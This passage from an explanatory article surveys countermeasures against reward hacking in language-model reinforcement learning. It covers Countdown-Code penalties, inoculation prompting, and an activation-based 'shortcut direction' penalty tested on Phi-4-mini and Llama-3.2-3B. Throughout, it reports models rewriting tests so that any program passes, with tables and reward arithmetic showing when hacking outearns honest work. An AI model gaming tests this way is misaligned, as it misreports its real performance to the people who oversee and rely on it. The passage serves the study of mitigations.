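The researchers tested countermeasures on this model:

| Countermeasure | Hacking during reinforcement learning | Real performance |
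|---|---|---|
| Removing the cheating examples first | Stayed near zero | Solved about 78% of problems, the best result |
| A flat penalty for hacks | Fell below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| A mild instruction not to edit the tests | Fell below 20% | Settled near 40% |
| A strict instruction not to edit the tests | Fell below 20% | Collapsed to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell below 20% | Dropped early, then partly recovered |

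The flat penalty subtracts p from the reward for a hack, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. An honest solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so a hack still earns 1 − p. Honest work earns more on average than hacking every time only if the model solves more than a share 1 − p of the problems, which is 75% when p = 0.25. The model could reach about 78% after clean training, which may be why even small penalties worked here. On tasks that a model solves 10% of the time, hacking would earn more even under the largest of these penalties.

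The penalty also needs a way to detect hacks. In Countdown-Code, every hack involves changing a file in a forbidden way, so a simple comparison of the files finds them all. Comparing files would not reveal that a program works only on small maps. Removing bad examples avoids the need for detection during reinforcement learning, but someone has to check the examples first. It also can't help if a model learns to hack without examples, as two of the eight models did.

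In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model to exploit the flaw during training, then leave out this instruction when people use the model. They want the model to connect hacking with the instruction, so that it behaves honestly when the instruction is absent. In Countdown-Code, this nearly eliminated hacking after training. Rogero describes the method as one of the more successful mitigations, but adds that researchers don't understand well why it works, that tests have found gaps, and that its developers recommend it only alongside other defenses.

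Inoculation prompting relies on the policy behaving differently under the training prompt than in real use, so hacking may return if something in real use resembles that prompt. Domain randomization, by contrast, is meant to make hacking unrewarding regardless of what the policy can detect.

### Penalizing an internal sign of shortcuts

*From Rebound to Remedy* uses a network's internal activity to decide which attempts to penalize. The researchers trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could rewrite the tests, though nobody told them to.

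Without a countermeasure, both models often rewrote the tests for about the first ten steps, but the new tests still contained real checks that their programs failed. Because this earned little reward, the models switched to trying to solve the problems honestly until around step 25. Most of the problems were too hard for them, and they then went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass. This return to rewriting tests occurred with five different random seeds.

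The amount of reward from honest solutions largely determined when hacking returned. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never went back to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, hacking returned sooner. A low hacking rate early in training is weak evidence that a countermeasure has worked, because the rate fell for a while here without one.

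To build their penalty, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences about situations unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. The average difference in the network's internal activity between them gave a "shortcut direction". An attempt gets a high score z if its activity points further in this direction than is usual for attempts at the same problem. Where z is positive, the penalty is either

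reward − α × z

or

reward × (1 − α × σ(z)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For example, a hack might earn the full 3.5 points and have z = 1. An honest program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5 if its z is not positive.

| Penalty | Hack's reward with α = 1 | Hack's reward with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Multiplying | 0.94 | −1.62 |

Only the multiplying penalty with α = 2 makes the hack worse than an honest failure. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, whose hacking rate under the multiplying penalty was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

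The researchers also tried a penalty from an AI judge, and trained models that did not have permission to edit the tests. After training, they measured hacking when models had permission to edit the tests, and problem-solving when they did not. Both penalties in the last two rows use α = 2.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
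| Could not edit the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Could edit, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Could edit, AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Could edit, subtracting penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Could edit, multiplying penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplying penalty worked best among the penalties, and it did not require anyone to describe the hack in advance. On newer models, it reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% at 4 billion parameters and from 75.2% to 16.0% at 8 billion. But for Phi-4-mini and Llama, simply denying permission to edit the tests led to much less hacking and better problem-solving. The penalty might be more valuable for tasks that legitimately require editing tests, but the experiments included no such tasks.
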